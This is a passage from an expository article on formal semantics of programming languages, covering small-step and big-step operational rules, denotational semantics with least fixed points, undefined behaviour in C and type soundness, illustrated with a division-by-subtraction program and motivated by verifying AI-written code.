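# Formal semantics of programming languages and its use in verifying AI-written code and neural networks

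## What a formal semantics is and why proofs about programs need one

A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every program in a programming language does. The language's syntax determines only which strings of characters count as programs. Most languages in everyday use have an exact syntax, but their manuals or standards explain in English what programs do. Programmers manage with these explanations and some experimentation. A proof about a program has to start from exact definitions, and an English manual tends to skip some cases and describe others so loosely that two careful readers understand the same program differently.

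Language models now write programs, and a proof can establish that such a program does what it should without anyone having to trust the model. A trained neural network is also a program, so a claim about its behaviour on every input of a given kind needs the same kind of precise definitions.

### One expression, several values

The expression −7 / 2 is legal in both C and Python. The exact quotient is −3.5, so if the result has to be an integer, −3 and −4 are both reasonable. C discards the fraction, which gives −3. Python's integer division operator is //. *PEP 238* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001), the proposal that introduced it, defines a // b as the floor of a/b, the largest integer that does not exceed it, so −7 // 2 is −4. The quotient times the divisor plus the remainder must equal −7, so the remainder is −1 in C and 1 in Python.

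Both languages chose their results deliberately. In a mailing-list message, *Integer division and remainder*, Peters (2001) called Python's choice "very deliberate" and took the blame for pushing for it. In C, the 1989 standard let each compiler round a negative quotient up or down. Gwyn (1996), in *Specify truncation for signed integer division*, explains that this was meant to let compilers use the processor's own division instruction without extra code. The standards committee settled on a single rule after hearing that the variation surprised Fortran programmers and that a fixed rule would barely slow programs down. Until then, −7 / 2 had no single value even within C. Python's result has also changed, from −4 in Python 2 to −3.5 in Python 3.

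Python and C also differ on division by zero. In Python it raises an exception, according to the manual section *Binary arithmetic operations*. *Division operator /*, a page of IBM's compiler documentation, warns that the result is undefined in C. "Undefined" here means that the C standard places no requirement on what such a program does.

### What "correct" can mean

A program is correct if it does what it is supposed to do. A formal semantics defines what the program does, and a separate specification formally states what it must do. Without both, the claim that a program is correct has no precise meaning.

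Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, begin with binary numerals. A numeral is a string of digits, such as 1101. A number is what the string stands for, in this case thirteen, and 001101 stands for the same number. Four equations fix the number V[n] for every numeral n:

- V[0] = 0
- V[1] = 1
- V[n0] = 2 × V[n]
- V[n1] = 2 × V[n] + 1

The schoolroom method of adding binary numerals column by column and carrying ones is a procedure on strings. Given numerals m and n, it produces a string m ⊕ n. The method is correct if V[m ⊕ n] = V[m] + V[n] for all m and n, where + is ordinary addition of numbers. One can prove this by induction on the length of the numerals. Scott and Strachey remark that the question of correctness "did not even make sense" before anyone had written the four equations.

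The equation for ⊕ is a specification that is easy to get right, but others are harder. The textbook chapter *Axiomatic Semantics* gives the task of finding the smaller of two nonnegative integers m and n, and its specification requires the result to be at most m, at most n, and at least 0. This omits the condition that the result equals m or n, so the program minimum := 0 satisfies the specification for every input. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid, so it would not expose the gap.

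### A small language and a division program

The classical methods are easiest to learn on a language with almost nothing in it. The one here has expressions E, conditions B and commands C (the letter has nothing to do with the language C):

```
E ::= n | x | E + E | E − E | E × E
B ::= true | false | E = E | E ≤ E | not B | B and B
C ::= skip | x := E | C ; C | if B then C else C | while B do C
```

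Here n is any integer constant and x any variable. The command skip does nothing. An assignment x := E evaluates E and stores the result in x. A semicolon puts one command after another, "if" chooses between two commands, and "while" tests its condition and, if it is true, runs its body and tests again. All variables hold integers, and their values at one moment make up the state. *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics* (Plotkin 2004, a journal reprint of lecture notes from 1981) uses nearly the same language.

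The integers are unbounded, as in mathematics, but they could have been defined differently. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) compares three things a computer might do when a sum is too large to store. If the machine can store only 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 2 + 3 may have no result, so that the program never completes the operation; it may be 3, the largest number available; or it may be 1, because counting wraps round to 0 after 3. Each is a possible meaning of the plus sign. With unbounded integers the question doesn't arise, but someone must consider it again when the program moves to a real machine.

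Hoare's paper also supplies the program that serves as the running example:

```
q := 0; r := a;
while b ≤ r do (r := r − b; q := q + 1)
```

It divides a by b through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. (Hoare used x and y instead of a and b, and set r before q. Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* reproduces a quotient-and-remainder program from two years before Hoare's.) With a = 7 and b = 2, r starts at 7 and falls to 5, 3 and 1 while q rises to 3. The loop then stops because 2 ≤ 1 is false.

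With b = 0, the program never ends. Each pass subtracts 0 from r, so the condition 0 ≤ 7 stays true and q keeps growing. Division by zero, which raises an exception in Python and is undefined in C, is therefore an endless loop in this program. The program's result for −7 / 2 also differs from both Python's and C's. With a = −7 and b = 2, the condition is false at the start, so the program stops immediately with q = 0 and r = −7.

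Hoare avoided that case by admitting only nonnegative integers. His specification is that when the program ends, a = r + b × q and b ≤ r is false. He called this a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness, and it is easy to see how much it lets through. A program that never ends satisfies it, because the condition applies only at the end. So does this one:

```
a := 0; b := 1; q := 0; r := 0
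```

The program changes its inputs and then computes the correct result for the new values. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* states the same task for Why3, a program-verification tool, without these gaps. The inputs must satisfy 0 ≤ a and 0 < b, and the program cannot assign to either. Its result q must satisfy a = q × b + r for some r with 0 ≤ r < b. The text also specifies that r decreases on every pass without going below zero, so the loop must end.

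### Three ways to define what a program does

The explanations of "while" and the semicolon above are still in English and no better than a manual's. Three traditions replace such explanations with mathematics, and the next three sections apply each tradition to the division program.

Axiomatic semantics consists of rules for proving what holds before and after a program runs. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), a lecture at the Collège de France, starts its history with Alan Turing's 1949 paper *Checking a large routine*. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) wanted a rigorous standard for proofs about programs. He attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and required a proof for each box that if the proposition on the arrow in is true, the proposition on the arrow out will be true. Floyd credited this method to Perlis and Gorn, and he proposed that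 such standards of proof could define a language independently of any system that runs it. Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. His basic statement, now written {P} C {Q}, is that if P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. He hoped for more reliable programs and for language standards that would consist of axioms and could deliberately leave matters such as overflow open.

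Denotational semantics assigns each piece of a program a mathematical object, usually a function, and builds the object for the whole from the objects of its parts. The four equations for numerals are a small example. For a command, the object is a function from states to states. Strachey presented an early version of the idea at a conference in 1964, but he and Scott later described it as mathematically unsatisfactory, because nobody knew whether some of the objects it needed existed. They began to collaborate in the autumn of 1969, and Scott's *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1970) set out a theory that was "mathematical rather than operational in its approach". They wanted a standard for judging implementations. If the semantics assigns a program a certain function, every machine that runs the program has to give that function's answers, just as a desk calculator has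 to add correctly.

Operational semantics defines the meaning of a program by rules for running it. Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef (1999), in *Structural Operational Semantics*, name John McCarthy as an early advocate, and Algol 60 and PL/I among the languages that received a full operational definition. One early method was to describe an imaginary machine with stacks for commands and intermediate results. Plotkin, teaching at Aarhus University, worked through such a machine for his small language and found the method "somehow a little too indirect". His notes pair a program with its data and give rules for each step from one pair to the next. He wanted short definitions that would formalise the way people already explain a language in words and require very little mathematics, though he admitted that this was "rather a pious hope than a statement of fact". Plotkin (2004), in *The origins of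 structural operational semantics*, recounts that many people had been developing the ideas since the early 1970s.

Someone proving a compiler correct will probably want the definition that gives execution steps, while someone proving that a particular program divides correctly will want Hoare's rules. A language can have all three definitions, but then somebody has to prove that they agree.

### Proof tools and what a proof rests on

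Hoare's proof about the division program has twelve numbered lines for four assignments and a loop, and he called it "excessively tedious". Floyd had already proposed that the programmer attach propositions to the entrance of the flowchart and to one arrow in each innermost loop, and that a theorem-proving program complete the proof. Two kinds of software now do most of this work.

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs and having a machine check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best-known examples. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. The rest of the system may contain elaborate search procedures or a language model that guesses at proofs, but errors there do little harm because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step, whether a person or a program wrote it.

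A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The formula may involve numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. To prove a formula, one gives the solver its negation, and the proof succeeds if the solver finds that no values satisfy the negation. In the division program, for instance, the equation a = q × b + r must still hold after each pass of the loop, which requires proving that if a = q × b + r, then a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b). Hoare derived nearly the same fact by hand from his axioms for arithmetic, but a solver can prove it unaided. On harder formulas the solver may run out of time or stop without an answer, and in Filliâtre's version a person still supplies the equation.

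Neither tool removes the need to trust something. Hoare wrote in 1969 that confidence in a program could be limited only by the reliability of the electronics, but only after the program, its compiler and the hardware design had all been proved correct. Everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the running program is now called the trusted base. It includes the semantics, the specification, the proof checker, any unverified tools used along the way, and the hardware. Auditing it is slow, and is covered in the section "Judging what a claim of verification covers". The semantics is perhaps the easiest part to overlook, because a mistake in it leaves every step of the proof valid. For example, a proof that relies on −7 / 2 being −4 holds under Python 2 but does not apply to a program in C.

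## Writing an operational semantics, the rules by which a program runs

Six rules define how every program in the small language runs. They describe a machine that holds a command C, the part of the program still to run, and a state s. The pair (C, s) is called a configuration. The notation (C, s) → (C', s') means the machine goes from the first configuration to the second in a single step. A definition made of such steps is called a small-step semantics.

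### Reading the rules

An inference rule has its premises above a horizontal line and its conclusion below. Anyone who has established the premises may infer the conclusion. A rule with no premises always applies and needs no line. The letters stand for any command, expression, condition or state, and s[x ↦ v] is the state s with the value of x changed to v. Bauereiss and Lennon-Bertrand (2024), in *Proof Assistants*, a Cambridge lecture course, give essentially these rules for the same five commands:

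```
Assign     E has value v in s
           ------------------------------
           (x := E, s) → (skip, s[x ↦ v])

Seq-Skip   (skip; C, s) → (C, s)

Seq-Step   (C1, s) → (C1', s')
           ---------------------------
           (C1; C2, s) → (C1'; C2, s')

If-True    B is true in s
           -----------------------------------
           (if B then C1 else C2, s) → (C1, s)

If-False   B is false in s
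           -----------------------------------
           (if B then C1 else C2, s) → (C2, s)

While      (L, s) → (if B then (C; L) else skip, s)
           where L is the loop while B do C
```

A separate definition gives the values of expressions, with one line for each form. A constant is its own value, a variable has its value in s, and the value of E1 + E2 is the sum of the values of E1 and E2. Conditions are defined the same way.

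Seq-Step runs one step of the first command in a sequence and leaves the second unchanged. Once the first command becomes skip, Seq-Skip removes it. The While rule replaces the loop with an "if" that contains the body followed by a copy of the loop, and If-True or If-False then tests the condition. No rule applies to skip alone, so the machine halts at (skip, s), and s is the result.

### Running the division program

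With a = 7 and b = 2, the two opening assignments take four steps and leave q = 0 and r = 7. Write W for the loop, while b ≤ r do (r := r − b; q := q + 1). Its first pass takes six steps:

| Step | Main rule | Still to run afterwards | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | While | if b ≤ r then ((r := r − b; q := q + 1); W) else skip | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | If-True | (r := r − b; q := q + 1); W | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | Assign | (skip; q := q + 1); W | 0 | 5 |
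| 4 | Seq-Skip | q := q + 1; W | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Assign | skip; W | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Seq-Skip | W | 1 | 5 |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 also need Seq-Step, because the command that runs sits inside a longer sequence. In step 3 it sits two levels deep. The full justification of a step is a derivation, a tree in which every line follows from the lines above it by one of the rules. For step 3, with s as the state before the step and s' as s[r ↦ 5], the derivation is:

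```
r − b has value 5 in s
-------------------------------------------------------------- Assign
(r := r − b, s) → (skip, s')
-------------------------------------------------------------- Seq-Step
(r := r − b; q := q + 1, s) → (skip; q := q + 1, s')
-------------------------------------------------------------- Seq-Step
((r := r − b; q := q + 1); W, s) → ((skip; q := q + 1); W, s')
```

After the first pass the state has q = 1 and r = 5, after the second q = 2 and r = 3, and after the third q = 3 and r = 1. The While rule then produces its "if" once more. Because 2 ≤ 1 is false, the If-False rule applies and leaves skip. The whole run takes 24 steps.

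### Whole results instead of steps

Often nobody cares about the 24 steps, only about the final state. A big-step semantics defines a relation (C, s) ⇒ t, which means that C, started in state s, finishes in state t. The rules for sequences and loops, again with L for while B do C, are:

```
Seq          (C1, s1) ⇒ s2    (C2, s2) ⇒ s3
             ------------------------------
             (C1; C2, s1) ⇒ s3

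While-False  B is false in s
             -----------------------
             (L, s) ⇒ s

While-True   B is true in s1    (C, s1) ⇒ s2    (L, s2) ⇒ s3
             ----------------------------------------------------------
             (L, s1) ⇒ s3
```

The derivation for the division loop uses While-True three times, each nested in the last premise of the one before, and While-False once, when r = 1.

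Bauereiss and Lennon-Bertrand prove that the two definitions agree, meaning that (C, s) ⇒ t holds exactly when small steps lead from (C, s) to (skip, t). They prove one direction by induction on the big-step derivation and the other using the lemma that if (C, s) → (C', s') and (C', s') ⇒ t, then (C, s) ⇒ t. For programs that end, the choice between the definitions is therefore a matter of convenience. Leroy and Grall (2008) report in *Coinductive big-step operational semantics* that big-step rules make it relatively easy to prove even fairly complex compiler optimisations correct for such programs, while small-step proofs are harder even for simple compilers. However, the small-step proofs also cover programs that never end.

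### Endless loops and stuck programs

With a = 7 and b = 0, the small-step rules give an infinite sequence that repeats the six steps of the table while q grows. The big-step rules give no derivation. To see why, suppose some finite derivation showed (W, s) ⇒ t for a state s with b = 0 and r = 7, and take the smallest such derivation. It must end with While-True, because 0 ≤ 7 is true. Its last premise is then (W, s') ⇒ t, where s' still has b = 0 and r = 7. The derivation of this premise is smaller, which contradicts the choice of the smallest one.

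The language so far has no run-time errors. Bauereiss and Lennon-Bertrand prove that every configuration other than (skip, s) has a next step. If we add an expression E1 / E2, we have to choose whether −7 / 2 is −3 or −4 and decide what to do when the divisor is 0. If we give E1 / E2 a value only when the divisor is not 0, neither Assign nor any other rule applies to x := 7 / 0. The configuration is then stuck, meaning that the program has not finished but has no next step.

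In the small-step semantics, one program runs forever and the other gets stuck, meaning that it halts before reaching skip. The big-step semantics can't distinguish them, because neither has a final state. *Smallstep*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations*, explains that the difference matters because a language with general loops can't avoid endless ones, whereas stuck programs are errors that a language designer wants to prevent. Defining "runs forever" as "has no final state" also gives wrong results whenever a rule is missing. Without While-False, for example, every loop would seem to run forever.

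Leroy and Grall's repair is a second relation for divergence, that is, for running forever. They worked with a small functional language, but the idea carries over to loops. One of the rules would be:

```
B is true in s    (C, s) ⇒ s'    (while B do C, s') ⇒ ∞
-------------------------------------------------------
(while B do C, s) ⇒ ∞
```

Ordinary rules are read inductively, so only finite derivations count, but this rule is read coinductively, so infinite derivations count as well. With b = 0, the claim for q = 0 depends on the claim for q = 1, which depends on the claim for q = 2, and so on without end, which the coinductive reading allows. The command x := 7 / 0 satisfies neither relation, so it must have gone wrong. Leroy and Grall prove that no program in their language both returns a value and diverges.

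Allowing infinite derivations for the ordinary rules, instead of adding the new relation, would produce spurious results. While-True copies its final state unchanged from premise to conclusion, so an infinite derivation would justify (W, s) ⇒ t for every state t. *Generalizing inference systems by coaxioms* (2017) removes these results with extra rules, called coaxioms. A result then counts only if it also has a finite derivation that may use the coaxioms, and for a diverging program the only such result is a special value ∞.

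Many people will find fuel easier to use. The semantics becomes an ordinary function that takes a number n along with C and s, and n goes down by one at each recursive call, as *Flag-Based Big-Step Semantics* (2016) describes. In the small language, n only needs to go down by one for each pass through a loop. The function returns a final state, an error, or "out of fuel". The division program needs three units of fuel to divide 7 by 2 and runs out for every n when b = 0, while x := 7 / 0 returns an error immediately. A proof of divergence has to cover every n, since a run that runs out of fuel might have finished with a larger n. *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (2020) proves by induction that a functional definition in this style agrees with traditional big-step rules for the paper's case-study language.

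### Threads and other sources of choice

Threads are a stronger reason to use small steps. Let C1 ∥ C2 run two commands at once on the same state. It needs the following rule, a mirror image for the right-hand thread, and a rule that turns skip ∥ skip into skip:

```
(C1, s) → (C1', s')
---------------------------
(C1 ∥ C2, s) → (C1' ∥ C2, s')
```

In the program (x := 1; x := x + 1) ∥ x := 5, the final value of x is 2 if x := 5 runs first, 5 if it runs last, and 6 if it runs between the other two assignments. A big-step rule that ran each thread from start to finish, in either order, would give 2 or 5 but never 6. The result 6 depends on a state halfway through the left-hand thread, and a big-step relation contains only initial and final states.

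A small-step semantics can still miss possible behaviors of a concurrent program if its steps are too large. The Assign rule reads x and writes the new value in a single step, so x := x + 1 ∥ x := x + 1 always adds 2. On a machine that reads and writes separately, if x starts at 0, both threads may read 0 and then write 1. To allow for this, the semantics has to evaluate expressions in small steps too.

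Without ∥, the language is deterministic. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh state that, in a language of this kind, a command run from a given state has at most one final state. The notes give two reasons to want a non-deterministic semantics, which are choices that arise at run time and details that the definition leaves open on purpose. As an example of the second, the chapter *General principles* of the draft C++ standard leaves unspecified the order in which a function call evaluates its arguments. An implementation may follow any of the allowed executions, so a proof about such a program has to hold for all of them.

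### Undefined behaviour

A semantics can treat 7 / 0 in several ways. It can invent a value, an approach *Smallstep* considers for the sum of a number and a list, where the list could count as 0, and dismisses as "a bit of a hack". A semantics can also include a rule that leads to an explicit error configuration, which would model Python's exception, or it can leave the configuration stuck, with a separate proof that the programs of interest never reach it. Finally, it can place no constraint on what happens next, which the C standard calls undefined behaviour. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* contrasts this with unspecified behaviour, where the standard offers two or more options, and with implementation-defined behaviour, where each compiler must choose and document a behaviour.

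Rules can express undefined behavior in two ways. They can leave the configuration stuck, with an agreement that an implementation may do anything from there on, or they can give it a step to every configuration. The claim that x is positive in every final state holds trivially of a stuck program, which has no final states, but fails if the program can step anywhere. Someone who uses stuck configurations therefore has to prove separately that the program never reaches one.

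Signed integer overflow in C is the standard example. Myers (2013), in *Floating-point exceptions and 6.5#5*, quotes the relevant clause, which covers any result that is "not mathematically defined or not in the range of representable values". Division by zero falls under the first half and overflow under the second. A C int usually has 32 bits and holds values up to 2,147,483,647, so a rule for C would give E1 + E2 a value only if the sum fits. This changes what the division program does when b = 0. On unbounded integers it runs forever, but in C, q reaches 2,147,483,647 and the next q := q + 1 has undefined behaviour.

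Compilers use the missing requirement to simplify code. Programmers sometimes try to guard against signed overflow with the test x + 1 > x. The test is true in every configuration where x + 1 has a value, so a compiler may delete it, and Svoboda writes that many do. For the same reason, a compiler may replace (x * 4) / 4 with x when x is signed. This replacement would be wrong for unsigned integers, because the standard requires their results to wrap round. With 32-bit unsigned integers and x = 2,000,000,000, the expression gives 926,258,176.

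According to Svoboda, the C committee's study group holds that a program must reach an undefined operation before it loses its guarantees, and that any output before that point must appear as written. However, a compiler may drop an earlier assignment whose effects nobody can observe if it matters only in runs that go on to reach the undefined operation.

GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* notes that C now requires two's complement, in which wrapping is natural, but programs that rely on signed wrapping can still fail. GNU's compiler makes them work with the option -fwrapv, but other compilers need not have such an option. A proof that assumes wrapping therefore applies only to programs compiled with one. The C standards committee is shortening the list of undefined behaviours. Uecker (2026), in *Ghosts and Demons*, counts 45 that the committee had voted to remove in the next standard by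 August 2026. Signed overflow and division by zero were still on the list, and Uecker plans to make both trap, which would catch the error at run time.

### Type soundness

A type system can rule out many stuck configurations before a program runs. Suppose the small language had a single class of expressions for both numbers and truth values. Then 1 + true would be legal syntax, and no rule would give it a next step. A typing rule excludes it:

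```
e1 : int    e2 : int
--------------------
e1 + e2 : int
```

Type soundness is the theorem that well-typed programs never get stuck. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, introduced the usual way to prove it, which works directly on small-step rules. The method extends to references, exceptions and similar features, and Wright and Felleisen applied it to the core of the language Standard ML. In the form that Kavvos, in *Type Safety*, teaches, the theorem has two parts:

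- Progress: if e has a type, then e is a value or e → e' for some e'.
- Preservation: if e has a type and e → e', then e' has the same type.

Progress guarantees that a typed expression is either finished or can take a step. Preservation guarantees that the expression that results from the step also has a type, so progress applies again at every step of the run.

Addition shows how the proof goes. It has three small-step rules: one takes a step in e1, one takes a step in e2 once e1 is a number, and one replaces n1 + n2 with the sum. For progress, suppose e1 + e2 has type int. By the typing rule, so do e1 and e2, and by induction each is a value or can take a step. The only values of type int are numbers. So if e1 can take a step, or e1 is a number and e2 can take a step, the whole expression can too. If both are numbers, the last rule applies. For preservation, a step in e1 or e2 keeps that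 operand's type int by induction, so the whole expression still has type int. The last rule produces a number, which also has type int.

Failed cases are often the most useful part of such a proof. If division has the same typing rule as addition, the proof of progress fails at 7 / 0, which has type int but is not a value and cannot take a step. The designer must then add an error result and weaken progress to allow it, or give the divisor a type that excludes zero. Preservation fails if 3 ≤ 4 has the type of truth values but its rule produces the number 1, as it does in C. Then not (3 ≤ 4) steps to not 1, which is stuck. The proof fails at the rule for ≤, one step before the program gets stuck.

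Type soundness is a modest guarantee. A well-typed program may loop forever or compute the wrong quotient.

### Running the semantics itself

Rules in a suitable notation can run on a computer. The K framework, a system from Grigore Roşu and colleagues, takes a language's syntax and rules and produces an interpreter. In K's notation the assignment rule looks roughly like this:

```
rule <k> X := I:Int => .K ...</k>
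     <state>... X |-> (_ => I) ...</state>
```

The k cell holds the code still to run, and the state cell holds the variables. Each => replaces the term on its left with the term on its right, so the assignment becomes .K, the empty program, and X's old value becomes I. The three dots stand for the rest of a cell, which stays unchanged, so K needs no counterpart to Seq-Step here.

An executable semantics works as an interpreter, and if the tool records each step, it also produces a trace like the table for the division program. It can also serve as a test oracle, a source of correct answers for checking other software. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, used K in all these ways for a small C-like language. They ran 162 hand-adapted programs in K and compared the outputs with known answers, and they used K to discard faulty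 programs that a language model had translated from C++. A random generator supplied another 165 programs with no known answers, so they got the answers by running the rules. They also swapped the meanings of operators, such as + and −, and ran the altered rules to get correct traces for the altered language.

They then gave eleven language models a program and its rules and asked for the result. Under the standard small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct final state for 99% of the hand-adapted programs and QwQ 32B for 98%. With the operators exchanged, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%, but QwQ 32B fell to 7%, presumably because it kept treating + as addition. Producing complete traces was much harder. The best score was 35%, although the median trace for these programs has only 20 steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. An interpreter that K generates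 follows whatever rules it has, even unfamiliar or mistaken ones, so if the rule for −7 / 2 rounds the wrong way, every run will too. The section "Obtaining a semantics for a real language and testing it" covers how to find such mistakes.

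## Writing a denotational semantics, the function a program computes

With a = 7 and b = 2, the small-step rules take 24 steps to reach q = 3 and r = 1. A denotational semantics skips the steps and assigns each command a function from states to states, called its denotation. A loop can run forever, so the function is partial, meaning it may have no result for some states.

### One clause for each construct

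Double brackets mark a denotation, so ⟦C⟧ is the function for the command C. An expression denotes a function from states to integers, since its value depends on its variables:

```
⟦n⟧(s)       = n
⟦x⟧(s)       = s(x), the value of x in s
⟦E1 + E2⟧(s) = ⟦E1⟧(s) + ⟦E2⟧(s)
```

Conditions denote functions from states to true or false, with clauses of the same kind. Lennon-Bertrand (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, defines every command except the loop directly:

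```
⟦skip⟧(s)   = s
⟦x := E⟧(s) = s[x ↦ ⟦E⟧(s)]
⟦C1; C2⟧(s) = ⟦C2⟧(⟦C1⟧(s))
⟦if B then C1 else C2⟧(s) = ⟦C1⟧(s)  if ⟦B⟧(s) = true
                            ⟦C2⟧(s)  if ⟦B⟧(s) = false
```

The function for a sequence C1; C2 applies the function for C1 and then the function for C2 to the result. If either function has no result, the sequence has none. For the first two assignments of the division program, the clauses give ⟦q := 0; r := a⟧(s) = s[q ↦ 0, r ↦ s(a)].

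The semantics is compositional, meaning that each right-hand side uses only the denotations of the parts, never their text. Anyone who knows ⟦C1⟧ can work out what C1 contributes to any program, however C1 is written. The small-step rules aren't compositional, because the While rule copies the loop's text into the next configuration.

The mathematical objects used as denotations depend on the language. In Scott and Strachey's language, evaluating a condition can change the state, so a condition denotes a function that returns a truth value and a new state. A neural network denotes a function from input vectors to output vectors (see "Verifying a trained neural network"), and programs that train networks need denotations for gradients and probabilities (see "Checking the programs that train models").

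### The loop as the least solution of an equation

The operational While rule suggests that a loop L, while B do C, should have the same denotation as if B then (C; L) else skip. If w is the loop's unknown denotation, the clauses above turn this into an equation:

```
w(s) = w(⟦C⟧(s))  if ⟦B⟧(s) = true
       s          if ⟦B⟧(s) = false
```

This equation does not yet define w, because w appears on both sides. Let F be the operation that takes any partial function w and returns the function on the right-hand side. The equation then becomes w = F(w), and its solutions are the fixed points of F.

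Such equations can have no solution or too many. Lennon-Bertrand's examples are f(x) = f(x) + 1, which no total function on the integers satisfies, and f(x) = f(x), which every such function satisfies. Allowing partial functions solves the first problem, because a function that gives no result for any input satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1. The division loop's equation still has too many solutions. When b = 0 and r = 7, it requires only that w give the same result for q = 0, q = 1, q = 2 and so on, or no result for any of them. One solution gives no result for these states. Another returns a state in which every variable is 0, as if the division by 0 had succeeded.

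To find the right solution, start with the function w₀ that has no results, and let w₁ = F(w₀), w₂ = F(w₁) and so on. Then w₁ has a result only where the loop's condition is false at the start, and w₂ also has one where a single pass makes it false. In general, wₙ covers the states from which the loop stops after fewer than n passes. For the division loop, started with q = 0, the final values of q and r are:

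| | r = 1, b = 2 | r = 3, b = 2 | r = 5, b = 2 | r = 7, b = 2 | r = 7, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | none | none | none | none | none |
| w₁ | 0, 1 | none | none | none | none |
| w₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | none | none | none |
| w₃ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | none | none |
| w₄ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | none |

Dividing 7 by 2 takes three passes, so its result first appears in w₄. The fuel-based interpreter of the previous section needed three units rather than four because it uses no fuel for the last test. When b = 0 and r = 7, the value of wₙ₊₁ at q is the value of wₙ at q + 1. Since w₀ has no results, none of the later functions has a result for these values of b and r.

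The functions wₙ never give different results for the same input, so their union, w∞, is also a partial function. It has a result wherever some wₙ does. It is a fixed point of F, and every other fixed point agrees with it wherever it has a result. It is therefore the least fixed point, containing only the results that the equation forces, and ⟦while B do C⟧ is defined as this function.

Combining it with the two opening assignments gives the denotation of the whole division program D. Here a and b stand for their values in s, and ⌊a/b⌋ is a/b rounded down:

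```
⟦D⟧(s) = s[q ↦ 0, r ↦ a]                    if a < b
         s[q ↦ ⌊a/b⌋, r ↦ a − b × ⌊a/b⌋]    if 0 < b ≤ a
         no result                           if b ≤ a and b ≤ 0
```

The first line covers a = −7 and b = 2, where the program stops immediately. The last line covers b = 0 with a not negative. It also covers a = 7 and b = −2, where each pass makes r larger, so the loop never ends.

### Why a least solution exists

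We need a little order theory to show that this construction works for every loop. We write w ⊑ v if v has the same result as w wherever w has one. The function with no results, called ⊥ or "bottom", lies below all others. A chain is a sequence w₀ ⊑ w₁ ⊑ w₂ ⊑ …. Its least upper bound is the smallest element that lies above the whole chain. For partial functions, this is the union of the functions in the chain. A domain is a partially ordered set that has a least element and a least upper bound for every chain.

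An operation F on a domain is monotone if w ⊑ v implies F(w) ⊑ F(v). It is continuous if it also preserves the least upper bounds of chains, so that applying F to a chain's least upper bound gives the same element as applying F to each member and then taking the least upper bound of the results. The loop's F is continuous because F(w)(s) depends on w at no more than one state, ⟦C⟧(s), and if the union of a chain has a result at that state, some member of the chain has it too.

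An operation can be monotone without being continuous. One example is the operation G that maps a function w to the identity function if w has a result for every state, and to ⊥ otherwise. If each function in a chain has finitely many results but their union has a result for every state, G sends every member of the chain to ⊥ and the union to the identity. No program could compute G, since it would have to inspect infinitely many results before giving its first.

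Kleene's fixed point theorem states that a continuous F on a domain has a least fixed point, which is the least upper bound, or limit, of the chain ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)) and so on. By continuity, applying F to this limit gives the limit of F(⊥), F(F(⊥)) and so on. This is the same chain without its first element, so it has the same limit, and the limit is therefore a fixed point. To show that it is the least, let d be any fixed point. Since ⊥ ⊑ d, monotonicity gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(d) = d, then F(F(⊥)) ⊑ d, and so on. The whole chain lies below d, so its limit does too.

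Scott and Strachey worked with complete lattices, in which every subset has a least upper bound, so they had to add a "top" element above all the others. They suggested reading it as "overdefined", but admitted its use was less obvious than that of ⊥. Lennon-Bertrand's domains don't need a top.

### Functions that take themselves as arguments

Partial functions on states are enough for the small language. Scott's theory went further to handle languages that let a program store a procedure in a variable. In these languages, a state holds procedures as well as integers, and a procedure denotes a partial function from states to states. If x holds a procedure, that procedure can read x and so receive itself as part of its input.

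Ordinary sets can't provide such states, which was the gap in Strachey's early work. By Cantor's argument, any set has more partial functions to itself than elements, so there would be more possible procedures than states. But every procedure has to fit in some state.

Scott solved this problem by admitting only continuous functions, which are few enough for the required space to exist. He built that space as a limit of simpler spaces, much as the loop's denotation is a limit of simpler functions. Scott and Strachey used these spaces to model procedures that a program can assign to variables.

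### Agreement with the operational rules

The small language now has two definitions, and they are provably equivalent. For every command C and all states s and t, (C, s) ⇒ t holds exactly when ⟦C⟧(s) = t.

We prove the left-to-right direction by induction on the big-step derivation. Each rule matches a clause of the denotational definition. If the last rule is While-True, its premises give a state s2 with (C, s1) ⇒ s2 and (L, s2) ⇒ t. By induction, ⟦C⟧(s1) = s2 and ⟦L⟧(s2) = t. Because ⟦L⟧ is a fixed point of F, ⟦L⟧(s1) = ⟦L⟧(⟦C⟧(s1)) = t.

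From right to left, the proof is by induction on the structure of the command, and the loop needs a second induction inside the first. Suppose ⟦L⟧(s) = t. Then wₙ(s) = t for some n, so it is enough to show that wₙ(s) = t implies (L, s) ⇒ t. For n = 0 there is nothing to prove, because w₀ has no results. For n + 1, there are two cases:

- If B is false in s, then t = s, and While-False gives (L, s) ⇒ s.
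- If B is true in s, then ⟦C⟧(s) is some state s' with wₙ(s') = t. The outer induction gives (C, s) ⇒ s', the inner one gives (L, s') ⇒ t, and While-True combines them.

This direction works only because ⟦L⟧ is the least fixed point. The equation's other solution sets every variable to 0 when b = 0, but no derivation produces that result.

Since big steps agree with small steps, all three definitions of the language agree. A command in the small language can't get stuck, so ⟦C⟧(s) has no result exactly when C runs forever from s. If the language had division, ⟦C⟧ would need an error result to distinguish x := 7 / 0 from an endless loop.

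### Exchanging one piece of code for another

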